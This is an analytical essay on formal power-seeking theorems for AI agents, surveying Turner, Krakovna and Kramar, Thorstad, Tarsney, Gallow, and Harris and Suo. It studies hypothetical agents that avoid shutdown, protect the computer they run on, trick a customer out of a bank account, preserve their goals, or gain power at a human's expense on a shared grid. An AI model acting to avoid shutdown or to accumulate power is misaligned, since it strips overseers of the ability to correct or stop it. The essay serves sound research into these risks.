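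This analysis is theoretical, and Turner and Tadepalli ran no training to test it. They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, so advanced ones will produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward function. This prediction assumes that different rewards instil different goals in the trained agent, which they also label as speculation. They add that the conclusion is less worrying if the AI's goals match ours. For example, we would want a robot mapmaker to avoid being switched off by accident.

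### Goals that training leaves open

Developers reward what they want and correct what they don't, so a trained agent's goal is not a random draw from all possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask how much of the result still holds in that case. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible.

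One example is CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it never met in training, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to further new states. Training did not constrain the rewards of any of these states, so we can shuffle those rewards and the goal stays compatible with training. If shutdown is optimal under some compatible goal, we can swap its reward with that of a state the agent could visit repeatedly. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other repeatedly, so after the swap it does better to stay on.

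If there are n such revisitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is at least 75% with three states and 99% with 99 states. A state counts only if the agent is patient enough that its discounted visits to that state add up to more than one. For example, if the agent takes ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the discount factor γ must be above about 0.82.

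The proof depends on two strong assumptions. No state from training may be reachable from the new one, and training must pick a goal from the compatible set at random, with equal chances. Together, these prevent an agent from generalising. Even if a developer trained an agent to accept shutdown in a thousand situations, each unfamiliar shutdown state could have any reward. Krakovna and Kramar list both among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

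### Turner's second thoughts

Turner now thinks that counting is a poor guide to what training produces. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he writes that he "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems", and he jokes in a footnote that the two papers made him an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. He relies on an analogy from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Of all the functions that fit a set of training examples perfectly, nearly all give wrong answers on new ones. If counting were a good guide, neural networks would memorise their examples and learn nothing general. Yet a network trained on sums with four-digit numbers does learn to add.

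The analogy undermines the assumption of equal chances in Krakovna and Kramar's proof. It does not show that trained agents will accept shutdown, since training could favour a dangerous goal as easily as a safe one. Turner's essay also excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents.

Turner's regret about optimal policies goes back to an older forum exchange. A critic argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and can't be used to predict how real systems behave. For example, the best possible arrangement of human neurons for having children would presumably include vast knowledge from birth, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner replied that the optimal case is the easier problem and a sensible place to start. Someone who can't guess how the chess champion Garry Kasparov will open a game can still be confident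 that he won't allow a checkmate in two moves.

Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying that he had been very wrong and that ignoring the point was a serious error that made his work much less influential than it could have been. In the note he still defended the theorems as results about the goals that a system represents internally and plans towards, rather than about the reward function that trained it. On that reading, they apply only to systems that plan in this way, and we would still need a reason to expect training to choose evenly among the goals they count.

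## Dreamland: how the count of states changes the score

A modeller must decide how many states there are before shuffling rewards among them. In the two-room environment, being off is one state and the right room has three. Thorstad uses a thought experiment called Dreamland to show how much depends on that choice.

Thorstad keeps the two rooms but replaces the off state with Dreamland, a closed network of states. The agent can step from any state in the network to any other, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, so an AI system in Dreamland is about as safe for its operators as one that is off. But if Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the theorem on options most goals favour entering it, whatever the discount rate.

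A dreamland with three states is already large enough. The state where the agent arrives can stand in for the right room's doorway, and the other two for the room's inner states. The agent can then make every move it could make in the right room, and a few more, such as staying in the doorway.

### Scoring the sheep

Suppose Dreamland has n states, the agent can stay in any of them or move to any other, and rewards are uniform as before. The agent can stay in whichever state has the highest reward, as in the right room, so Dreamland's POWER is n/(n + 1) for any γ.

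The last three columns of the table show how often each move from the start is best for an agent with γ close to 1.

| States in Dreamland | POWER there | Dreamland best | Left room best | Right room best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.750 | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| 9 | 0.900 | 74% | 9% | 17% |

A Dreamland with one state is the same as the old off state. With two states, Dreamland ties with the right room, and with three it scores higher. With a hundred states, entering Dreamland is best for about 97% of goals, although the rooms have not changed.

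Extra states raise the score only if the agent can choose between them. Suppose an off switch sends the machine into one of nine permanent off states, depending on the temperature of the building. Each of the nine scores 1/2, so using the switch has an expected POWER of 1/2. A machine that must count sheep in a fixed order also scores 1/2, however high it counts, because it has only one possible future. The agent's goals must also give the states different rewards. If a goal gives all nine the same reward, the agent gains nothing by choosing between them.

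Merging states can change the result as much as adding them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Turner what Pac-Man's "game over" screen shows. If it shows the final board or the score, there are many possible endings, and a patient agent tends to stay alive to reach the others. If it shows only the words "game over", every finished game ends in the same state. Turner agreed that agents maximising average reward would then have no particular tendency to avoid dying, and would be a poor model of how a smart agent behaves. He suggested considering agents with γ high but below 1 instead, since they still care about what happens before the end.

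### A cheap fix or a bad count

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) uses Dreamland to pose a dilemma for anyone who infers the behaviour of AI systems from the number of states. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then people could easily remedy shutdown avoidance by teaching AI systems about Dreamland and letting them take themselves out of action. Thorstad calls this the problem of threat durability: an argument for catastrophic risk must show that a danger exists and that people couldn't easily remove it.

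Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep are much alike and value all the sheep states about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this answer but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If a thousand sheep states can count as one, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

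The easy remedy looks harder when the agent would be giving up a larger world. Dreamland has the higher count because the rooms are tiny. A real system that stayed outside could reach far more states, and with its own computer it could probably simulate the same sheep. The outside would then contain a copy of Dreamland, so staying out would give the higher count.

The score also depends on whether the agent can enter Dreamland later. Suppose the right room has a door into a nine-state Dreamland. A patient agent in that room can settle in any of eleven states and scores 11/12, or 0.917, against 0.9 for an agent already in Dreamland. More sheep would raise both scores but never reverse their order. Nine goals in eleven would still take this agent to Dreamland eventually, which supports Thorstad. But it would go when its own goal favoured going, which may not be when its operators want it to.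 Real sheep-counting also needs a computer that people can unplug, so a system that wanted to count sheep for ever would have a reason to protect the computer, much as Omohundro's chess robot would.

The other answer, that the sheep are all alike, is better than Thorstad allows. It gives up the assumption that every state draws its own independent reward, but POWER can use any reward distribution. Suppose 90% of goals are indifferent between sheep and the other 10% give each sheep a separate random reward. Even an enormous Dreamland scores only about 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, which is less than either room scores. So we can consistently say that a thousand sheep states are worth little more than being off and that the rooms are worth more.

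But this requires a reason to think that goals distinguish between the states in the rooms more than between the sheep. Such a reason is easy to find for real shutdown, since an AI system that is off can't cure diseases or make money, and goals differ a great deal over such things. But that is a claim about goals, and a diagram of states can't establish it. Thorstad's conclusion about shutdown therefore seems too sceptical, but the criticism of counting still holds.

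The theorems about "most" goals are harder to repair in this way, because they cover every permutation of a goal's rewards. Shuffling the rewards of a goal that values all sheep equally usually produces goals that don't. To prevent this, we would have to allow only shuffles that move the sheep's rewards as a block, and Dreamland would then count as one place.

Tarsney compares the power of situations without counting states. Each strategy an agent could follow in a decision tree gives a *lottery*, a probability for each final outcome. Situation A gives more power than situation B if A makes available every lottery that B does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose A than B. Survival roughly meets this condition, because a surviving agent could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Dreamland doesn't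 meet it, because the rooms offer outcomes that Dreamland lacks. Dreamland counts as giving more power only if we may relabel outcomes, so that a sheep can stand in for a place in the right room. Turner and colleagues allow such relabelling, and so does one of Tarsney's weaker definitions.

But this stricter test rarely ranks real options, because most choices close off something. Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/3. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that likes every outcome but one should rule out the bad one, because it then gets something it likes for certain instead of with a chance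 of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise its chance, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. Which option attracts more agents depends on which kind of agent is more common.

### Goals the agent doesn't have

Thorstad also argues that permutations are "motivationally inert", meaning that we can learn little from them about how an agent will behave. Thorstad's example is an agent in the original two-room environment that values the off state at 3, each inner state of the left room at 2, each inner state of the right room at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent will switch itself off. If we swap the values of the off state and an inner state on the right, it will go right instead.

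There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight values. For a perfectly patient agent, switching off is better than every other choice in 321 of them, or 19%. But the agent acts on only one arrangement, and Thorstad argues that the others matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

An agent's values often could not easily have been rearranged. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. A different upbringing would not easily have swapped these values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, but adding these crimes does not make Thorstad much more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same holds for a superintelligent system, which would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude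 that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

Thorstad makes a related complaint about "designer neutrality" in the 2024 working paper. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people will make. At most, the theorems show that designers need to use some judgement.

The best defence is that random goals describe our ignorance. Tarsney uses them this way and doesn't claim that real AI agents' goals are random or close to it. Counting then gives a starting estimate, which evidence about training should change. Tarsney also notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

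If training gives Thorstad's agent the intended values 95% of the time and a randomly picked arrangement the other 5%, some other choice is at least as good as switching off in about 4% of cases (81% of the 5%). The 81% comes from counting permutations, but the 5% has to come from evidence about training, and most of the disagreement is about the 5%.

Some swaps are also more plausible than others. Thorstad learned a great deal about robbery growing up, so swapping the values of helping and robbing would take a drastic change. Krakovna and Kramar's proof involves unfamiliar states, where less stands in the way of a swap. Even there, what a system learned may carry over, just as someone raised not to rob people doesn't usually start when visiting a foreign city.

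### A chatbot that can't lose power

In a forum exchange with Turner, a critic raised the problem of choosing states with a more practical example, a chatbot that deals with customers. Suppose its state is all the text written so far, including any messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser window. Every message leads to a state the chatbot can't reach any other way, and no message reduces the number it could write next, so the future branches in the same way from every state. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, POWER is the same in every state, and no message counts as more power-seeking than any other, even one that tricks the customer into handing over control of a bank account.

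Turner accepted the calculation and saw no problem with it. He replied that the description of the states determines which goals we can express, and that the theory should reflect this. A goal defined over this chatbot's states is a preference for some texts over others. If nothing can stop the chatbot from writing, control over the outside world doesn't help it write what it prefers. The critic had in mind a chatbot that wants the customer's money and knows that people might interfere. Turner answered that this is a different model, whose states include money and the possibility of shutdown, so the scores can differ again.

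The critic then generalised the example to any environment by adding a log that records every action the agent chooses. In the two-room example, the agent would have three buttons in every state, including the off state, where pressing them only adds a line to the log. Each sequence of button presses would lead to a different state, so the off state would branch as much as the right room. If rewards are independent across these new states, the off state scores the same as every other state. The log would then remove the advantage of staying on, which seems absurd because nobody reads it.

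Turner replied by keeping the goals from the original environment. These don't depend on the log, so they give the same reward to all states that differ only in the log's contents. With those goals, the off state still scores 1/2 and the right room 2/3. The advantage disappears only if we average over goals that depend on the log, and such goals can make any sequence of button presses the best one. He made the same point on AXRP. If goals can depend on the whole history of actions and observations in a deterministic world, as many favour going left as going right in every situation, but a strong tendency returns if they depend only on the observations.

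The critic suggested giving more weight to goals with short descriptions, since a real AI system is more likely to have one. Turner agreed that POWER could incorporate such a weighting but doubted it would solve the problem, because many simple goals refer to past actions.

### Choosing the states

In a blog post, *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner answers the general objection that the choice of states is arbitrary. He argues that the states depend on how the designers encode the agent's observations and actions, and on how the world responds. If Pac-Man observes the game screen, we can't decide that dying to the red ghost is "5 googolplex" different endings, because that is a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false. If it were true, Turner writes, optimal agents would tend to die immediately.

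This stops a modeller from inventing states, but it doesn't deal with Dreamland, where the states are real and the agent can tell them apart. An encoding can also be far too detailed. A robot's camera can produce a vast number of different images, and hardly any goal worth considering treats them all as different. Filan raised a similar worry in the AXRP interview when he asked Turner whether goals should concern the temperature of the air or the position of every molecule in it. Turner instead preferred goals in the same format as the agent's actual task, which would probably divide the world into objects.

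A principled choice of states would need to include whatever can stop or restrict the agent, which the chatbot's text-only description leaves out. It would also need a weighting of goals, because the number of states has no meaning by itself. A useful test is to split a state into copies that every goal under consideration treats the same. If any score changes, the measure depends on how many labels the description uses. POWER passes this test when copies always share the same reward and fails it when each copy's reward is drawn separately.

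For a trained AI system, the distinctions that matter are those relevant to its own goals, and these may be much coarser than the distinctions between its inputs. Turner later took the theorems to be about goals that a system represents internally and plans towards, which suggests that the right states are the ones the system uses in planning. To choose the states for the chatbot, we would have to find out whether it distinguishes a thousand possible replies by their wording or by what they get the customer to do.

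## The same choice under different goals: which option gives more power

Even when everyone agrees on the states, a score such as POWER depends on which goals go into the average and how likely each one is. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can reliably predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. The proof relies on an example that shows how much this dependence matters by keeping the choice the same and changing only the goals.

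Now suppose there are ten outcomes instead of four, each with an equal segment of a wheel. Before the wheel spins, the agent can have one of two privileges. It can strike out one outcome, which leaves each of the other nine with a 1/9 chance, or it can boost one outcome from 10% to 25%, which lowers each of the others to 1/12.

The reasoning with ten outcomes is the same as with four. An agent that likes nine outcomes equally and hates the tenth strikes it out, because boosting one of the nine would leave a 1/12 chance of the hated outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome boosts it, because striking out another would raise the chance of the wanted outcome to only 1/9.

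The third row of the table covers goals that give each outcome an independent random value between 0 and 1, as in the two rooms. Ten such values add up to 5 on average. The lowest averages 1/11 and the highest 10/11. Striking out the lowest gives (5 − 1/11)/9, and boosting the highest gives (5 + 2 × 10/11)/12.

| Goals | Strike one out | Boost one |
|---|---|---|
| Likes all but one outcome | 1.000 | 0.917 |
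| Wants only one outcome | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| Independent and uniform | 0.545 | 0.568 |

If each outcome is a terminal state that the agent enters on its next step, these numbers are the POWER of the two situations at any discount rate. So which privilege gives more power depends on whether the agents are "easy to please" or "hard to please", in Tarsney's terms.

If we rescale an agent's goal so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, the agent prefers striking out when the other eight outcomes average more than 0.625 and boosting when they average less. The gap in the table is small, 0.545 against 0.568, but with independent uniform goals only about 11% of agents prefer striking out.

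As with the car on the one-way street, the option most agents prefer can have the lower average. If 55% of agents are easy to please and 45% are hard to please, most will strike out an outcome. But boosting has the higher average, 0.617 compared with 0.600, because it helps the hard-to-please agents more than it hurts the others.

### Four orderings

Partial rankings can reliably predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose, but no complete ranking can. Tarsney models an agent with unknown goals as one that maximises expected utility and draws its utilities from a probability distribution with three properties. Shuffling the utilities among the outcomes must not change their probability, which is the same idea as Turner and colleagues' permutations. Every region of possible utilities must have a nonzero probability. Total indifference must have probability zero, since an agent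 that doesn't care what happens hardly has goals.

Tarsney then defines four orderings by comparing the lotteries that each situation offers.

| Ordering | Situation A gives more power than B if | A random agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and at least one more | more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | certain to choose A, with probability 1 |
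| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | more likely to choose A |

These predictions hold for every distribution with the three properties.

Suppose there are three prizes and situation B is an even draw among them. In one version of A, the agent can take the same draw or have the first prize for certain. This satisfies inclusion but not interiority, because an agent that values the first prize less than the average of the other two gains nothing from the extra option. If the agents' values for the prizes are independent and uniformly distributed, half of all agents strictly prefer A and the rest are indifferent. If the indifferent agents toss a coin, 75% of all agents choose A.

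In another version, an agent in A names any prize and gets it half the time, with a 1/4 chance of each of the others. Every agent with a favourite does better in A, so A ranks higher by interiority. Such an agent would also accept some risk to move from B to A. For example, an agent that values the prizes at 1, 0.5 and 0 expects 0.5 from the draw in B and 0.625 from A, so it would accept up to a 20% risk that the move gives it its least favourite prize instead.

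Relabelling outcomes weakens the prediction. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the names of the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But half of the agents go each way, because those that prefer the first outcome to the second go up and the rest go down. Only agents that would have gone down anyway choose the second lower lottery.

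Free information counts as power on the inclusion ordering, or at least never reduces it, because an agent that learns something can ignore it and keep every lottery it had before. More money or computing capacity comes closer to interiority because it can help with almost any end, though Tarsney admits that the comparison idealises both resources.

### Why a complete ranking fails

Tarsney considers a measure that seems not to involve goals. It finds the highest probability that the agent could give to each set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities. For the wheel, the average is 0.555 for striking out and 0.583 for boosting.

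But each set of outcomes corresponds to the goal of an agent that likes everything in the set equally and nothing outside it. The measure is therefore an average over such goals that treats them all as equally likely.

A different distribution can put nearly all its weight on agents that like nine outcomes and hate one, with each outcome equally likely to be the hated one. This distribution is symmetric, and it needs only a tiny weight on everything else to satisfy the other two conditions. Nearly all of its agents strike out an outcome. Another distribution can put nearly all its weight on agents that want only one outcome, with each outcome equally likely to be the wanted one, and nearly all of those agents boost. A complete ranking has to put one privilege above the other or call them equal, and in every case nearly all the agents in at least one of these distributions will go against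 it.

Near-absolute power is the exception, because it beats boosting on every row of the table. Someone who can stop the wheel wherever they like has absolute power over it and can't do better under any goal. If they succeed only 95% of the time, with the other 5% spread evenly over the remaining segments, they get 0.95 when they want one outcome, 0.994 when they like nine, and 0.886 on average with independent uniform goals.

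An easy-to-please agent would still rather eliminate its one bad outcome, by 1 to 0.994. Tarsney allows for this kind of case, since most agents want near-absolute power unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would have to give up a lot to get it. The theory is therefore most informative about superhuman AI systems with a good chance of near-total control. It is much less informative about AI systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people get nowhere near such control and where pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

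### Ten times the reward

An average over goals also has a problem that a count of agents doesn't, because it depends on the scale of each agent's rewards. Suppose half of all agents are easy to please and half are hard to please. The average is (1 + 0.111)/2 = 0.556 for striking out and (0.917 + 0.25)/2 = 0.583 for boosting, so boosting gives more power. If all the easy-to-please agents' rewards are multiplied by ten, no agent behaves differently, because the plan that earned it the most before still does. But the averages become 5.06 for striking out and 4.71 for boosting, so striking out now gives more power.

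The obvious remedy is to put every goal on the same scale before averaging, but more than one scale is sensible. The 0.556 and 0.583 come from putting each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Another scale puts an ordinary spin of the wheel at 0 and the best outcome at 1, so that the score measures how much of the possible improvement a privilege gives. Striking out then gives an easy-to-please agent all of the possible improvement and a hard-to-please one about 1%, while boosting gives both a sixth. Striking out is now far ahead, with an average of 0.51 against 0.17 for boosting.

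Economists had faced the same difficulty with menus. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one thing from it later, as when booking a restaurant. A person with a preference for flexibility never thinks a menu is worse because it is longer, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps showed that, under a further condition, such a person acts as if they were unsure of their future tastes and valued a menu by adding up the value of its best dish for each possible taste. If we replace tastes with goals and menus with states, this sum is very close to an average optimal value.

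Suppose having fish on the menu adds 0.5 to the menu's value for a diner. The diner might have a 50% chance of a craving for fish worth 1 or a 10% chance of a craving worth 5, and would choose the same restaurant either way. Models of this kind therefore can't separate how much a person would want something from how likely they are to want it, a problem that Sadowski (2009) tries to solve in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*. Similarly, multiplying a goal's rewards by ten changes the ranking of states exactly as making the goal ten times more likely relative to the others would.

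Economists have worked around parts of this problem. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) widens the range of things that people choose between and obtains uniqueness results that Kreps's model could not give. It also allows for people who sometimes prefer to limit their own options, such as a dieter who picks a restaurant with no puddings. Sadowski lets the choice of menu depend on outside information. Both methods infer a person's uncertainty from their choices, but the goals in POWER's average reflect researchers' uncertainty, which can't be inferred from the AI system's choices.

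### Satisfied but not able to do much

The off state can also have the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues point out that this happens if the distribution consists of a single goal that rewards only the off state. In the two-room example, the off state then scores 1 and every state in either room scores 0.

A less extreme distribution can also reverse the ranking. If a share q of goals are of this kind and the rest are uniform, the off state scores q + (1 − q)/2 and the lower-right state scores (1 − q) × 2/3. The off state scores higher when q is above 1/7.

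Most people would not call this power. A prisoner who wants only to be in a cell gets everything they want, but they can't do any more than the prisoner next door. POWER adds what the agent gets from its situation to what it can achieve by choosing. To separate the two, one could subtract what the agent would get by following the best plan that ignores its goal. The off state would then score 0 under any distribution, because the agent has no choices there.

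The opposite error occurs with a machine that is very good at one thing. Suppose a machine can bring about the first of the ten outcomes for certain but can't otherwise influence the wheel. If each goal is to get one particular outcome, and all ten goals are equally likely, this machine scores (1 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.19, while the privilege of boosting any outcome to 25% scores 0.25. But if the first outcome is a world full of paperclips and the machine wants paperclips, it is far more worrying than a machine with that privilege.

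Scoring each machine only by its own goal would fix this, but it would make the claim that power is useful trivial. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends without cost, it is worth having only in the sense that free birthday candles are. We would also need to know the goal, and a measure based on many goals is supposed to help when we don't.

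### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, a philosopher, also starts from ignorance about an agent's goals but finds a weaker tendency towards power than Tarsney does. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each possible world a random number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The numbers are independent of each other, and their distributions are all symmetric around the same average. In any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, however much money or control one brings.

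With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be best. Suppose two acts each lead to a known world and a third leads to one of two worlds on a coin toss. If the desire for each world is drawn independently from the same bell curve, each sure act is best about 35% of the time and the gamble about 30%. The average of two random values tends to be closer to the middle than a single value, so the gamble is less often the best option and less often the worst.

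Gallow's general result is that acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be best. The measure of how little an act leaves to chance is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. It is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.35 for a boosted wheel, 0.33 for a wheel with one outcome struck out and 0.32 for an ordinary spin. This bias doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list of convergent goals. Self-improvement, for example, may leave more to chance, because an agent that improves its own mind can't easily predict what it will do afterwards.

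If the desires are independent in this way and each act leads to its own set of worlds, Sia chooses any given act out of n, including shutting down, with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts, that is at least 25%.

Over a sequence of choices, Gallow finds that Sia tends to pick acts that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, it will usually wait, since today's prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten. But this bias can also make Sia more likely to risk its life. In Gallow's example, Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Suppose it can play up to ten times and is equally likely to adopt any plan. Ten of the eleven plans begin by playing, so Sia is more likely to play than to stop.

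A third tendency is for Sia to keep its present desires, because an agent whose desires change will later pick things it doesn't want now. Philosophers disagree about this. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow and Tarsney differ mainly over what counts as the same outcome. In Tarsney's argument for survival, an agent that survives but does nothing faces the same lottery as one that dies. In Gallow's models, each world includes the act that led to it, so the world where Sia lives and does nothing differs from the one where Sia dies, and Sia may value them quite differently. No act then offers every lottery that another does, so inclusion never applies.

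It is reasonable to let an agent care about how it reached an outcome, but Gallow's assumption that the values Sia assigns to different worlds are independent is much harder to accept. If we learn that Sia loves a world with a million paperclips, we should expect it to like a world with a million and one. And if the worlds where Sia is dead and where it sits idle are nearly alike in everything else, Sia will value them about equally under most plausible goals, so Tarsney's argument for survival holds approximately. In a forum discussion of the paper, Gallow said that the probability distribution over Sia's desires was the right thing to object to, and asked which distribution critics would use instead.

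### Ignorance or training

One answer is to base the distribution over goals on our ignorance. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about a goal, we have no reason to favour one outcome over another, so the distribution should be symmetric. On the wheel, the hated segment is then equally likely to be any of the ten. But symmetry doesn't determine whether agents hate one outcome or nine, and which privilege gives more power depends on that.

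Assuming independent uniform rewards, as Turner and colleagues do in their worked examples, settles which option gives more power. They call this the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that builds in the least about rewards between 0 and 1. It still requires that agents value outcomes evenly across that range. Suppose instead that each outcome's value is the highest of three uniform draws, so that agents like most things fairly well. The values are still independent and symmetric, but striking out now averages 0.788 and boosting 0.786. Ignorance of agents' goals is enough to support Tarsney's partial orderings, but not a single number for every state.

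The other answer is that the distribution should describe the goals that training produces. Krakovna and Kramar's set of training-compatible goals is a step in this direction, and Gallow calls for empirical work on what future systems will want. The evidence so far is mixed. Thorstad reviews cases in which training went wrong. In one, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but in levels full of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. In another, a system that was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on its end.

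Thorstad doubts that failures like these will grow into goals that make disempowering humanity worthwhile, because many of them come from very simple systems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused on the grounds that this would cause needless harm. The answer is good evidence that the model has learned what people care about, but weaker evidence about which goals training gave it, since a system can describe values that don't govern its behaviour.

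The two pictures of training also suggest different distributions. Few futures would satisfy an agent that wants only keys. A system with roughly the usual human mix of concerns might be content with most futures as long as nothing terrible happened, which would make it more like the agent that rules out one outcome.

Goals drawn from training are the right ones for predicting what a system will do, but they measure its control poorly. If developers succeed in teaching a system to value being off, the off state's POWER goes up, and once enough of the distribution consists of such goals, letting people switch the system off counts as the power-seeking act. It is better to hold a wide range of goals fixed, compute the score under several quite different distributions, and rank two states only when their order is the same under all of them. The lower-right state scores higher than the off state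 under all three distributions, with 0.667 versus 0.5 for uniform goals, 1 versus 0.875 for agents that like all but one of the eight states, and 0.25 versus 0.125 for agents that want only one. The order of the two privileges on the wheel is not the same under every distribution, so they should stay unranked.

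## A person and an AI on one grid: whose power is measured

Every score so far has described one agent alone in its environment. People who ask whether an AI system is gaining power usually also want to know whether somebody else is losing it, which one agent's score can't show. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents on the same small grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, and computed a separate POWER for each. Edouard Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, where they did the work, and simonsdsuo is the forum name of Simon Suo.

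### One agent in a maze

They began with a single agent, using Turner and colleagues' formula and uniform rewards. At each step the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. On an open three-by-three grid, the centre scores highest and the corners lowest. An agent in the centre is at most two steps from any cell, while one in a corner may need four.

If the agent cares almost only about its next step, its score depends on how many cells it could be in next. By the rule used for the two rooms, the centre, with five such cells, scores about 5/6, an edge 4/5 and a corner 3/4.

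They then tried a seven-by-seven maze whose walls leave 31 cells open. At γ = 0.01, junctions score highest, followed by corridors and then dead ends, and a junction's location makes little difference. At γ = 0.99, the high scores cluster around a few cells in the middle. An agent at a central junction never needs more than seven steps to reach the best cell, while one at an outlying junction may need ten. The same thing happened on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

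Harris and Suo add that an agent's score in any given state always rises as the agent becomes more patient. That holds on these grids because the agent can stay in any cell indefinitely, but it isn't true in general. The lower-left state in the two-room example is a counterexample.

The maps suggest why patient agents might get in each other's way. If the same few places are valuable for almost any goal, two agents with unrelated goals may still want to be in the same place.

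### Training the human first

With two agents, a state is a pair of positions, so the three-by-three grid has 81 joint states. Both agents move at the same time.

The best policy for one agent depends on what the other does, so one could score the agents at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. But a game can have several equilibria, and the agents' scores would depend on which one is used. Harris and Suo get a single answer by fixing the order in which the agents learn.

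For each pair of goals, the human learns the best policy it can while the AI moves at random. This represents a person alone in nature, before anyone has built the AI. The researchers then freeze the human's policy and train the AI against it, on the assumption that a powerful AI learns so much faster than people that they seem to stand still. Finally they put the two policies together, work out how much each agent earns from every joint state, and average over many pairs of goals:

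POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_A(s, γ) − R_A(s)]

H is the human and A is the AI. V_H is the discounted reward the human earns from state s when the human follows its frozen policy and the AI follows the policy it learned in response. V_A is what the AI earns under the same two policies. E averages over pairs of goals drawn from a joint distribution, so the two goals can be identical, unrelated or something in between.

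In the main text of the posts, the formula for the human subtracts R_A(s), the AI's reward. This looks like a misprint, because the technical appendix has R_H(s) there. The published scores are the same either way, since both rewards average 1/2 in every state.

The AI's score is the best that anything could do against this particular human. The human's score measures how well habits learned before the AI arrived still work after the AI has adapted to them. A human who could learn again would do at least as well against the same AI, so part of any gap between the scores comes from assuming that only the AI can adapt.

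### Same goals, unrelated goals

When both agents always have the same goal, their scores are identical in every state, because they collect the same rewards at the same moments. The human then benefits from the AI's freedom, even more than from its own. On the small grid, the human scores 0.9139 when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and 0.9206 when the positions are reversed, presumably because the AI learned last and makes better use of the centre.

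When the goals are unrelated, the human still does best in the centre, but now does worse when the AI is there too. The AI's score depends on its position and hardly at all on the human's. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5, so states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

Harris and Suo also tried mixtures, in which the agents share a goal with some probability and otherwise have unrelated goals. The correlation between the agents' scores stayed negative until that probability reached about 0.2. As Harris and Suo acknowledge, this threshold depends heavily on the method of mixing goals. They also warn that a high correlation between two agents' goals can be misleading, because the AI's favourite states might still be among the human's worst.

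### Why the AI's freedom costs the human anything

On these first grids the agents can pass through each other, but the AI's position still matters to the human because each goal gives a separate random reward to every joint state. The human's reward for standing in a given cell therefore changes whenever the AI moves.

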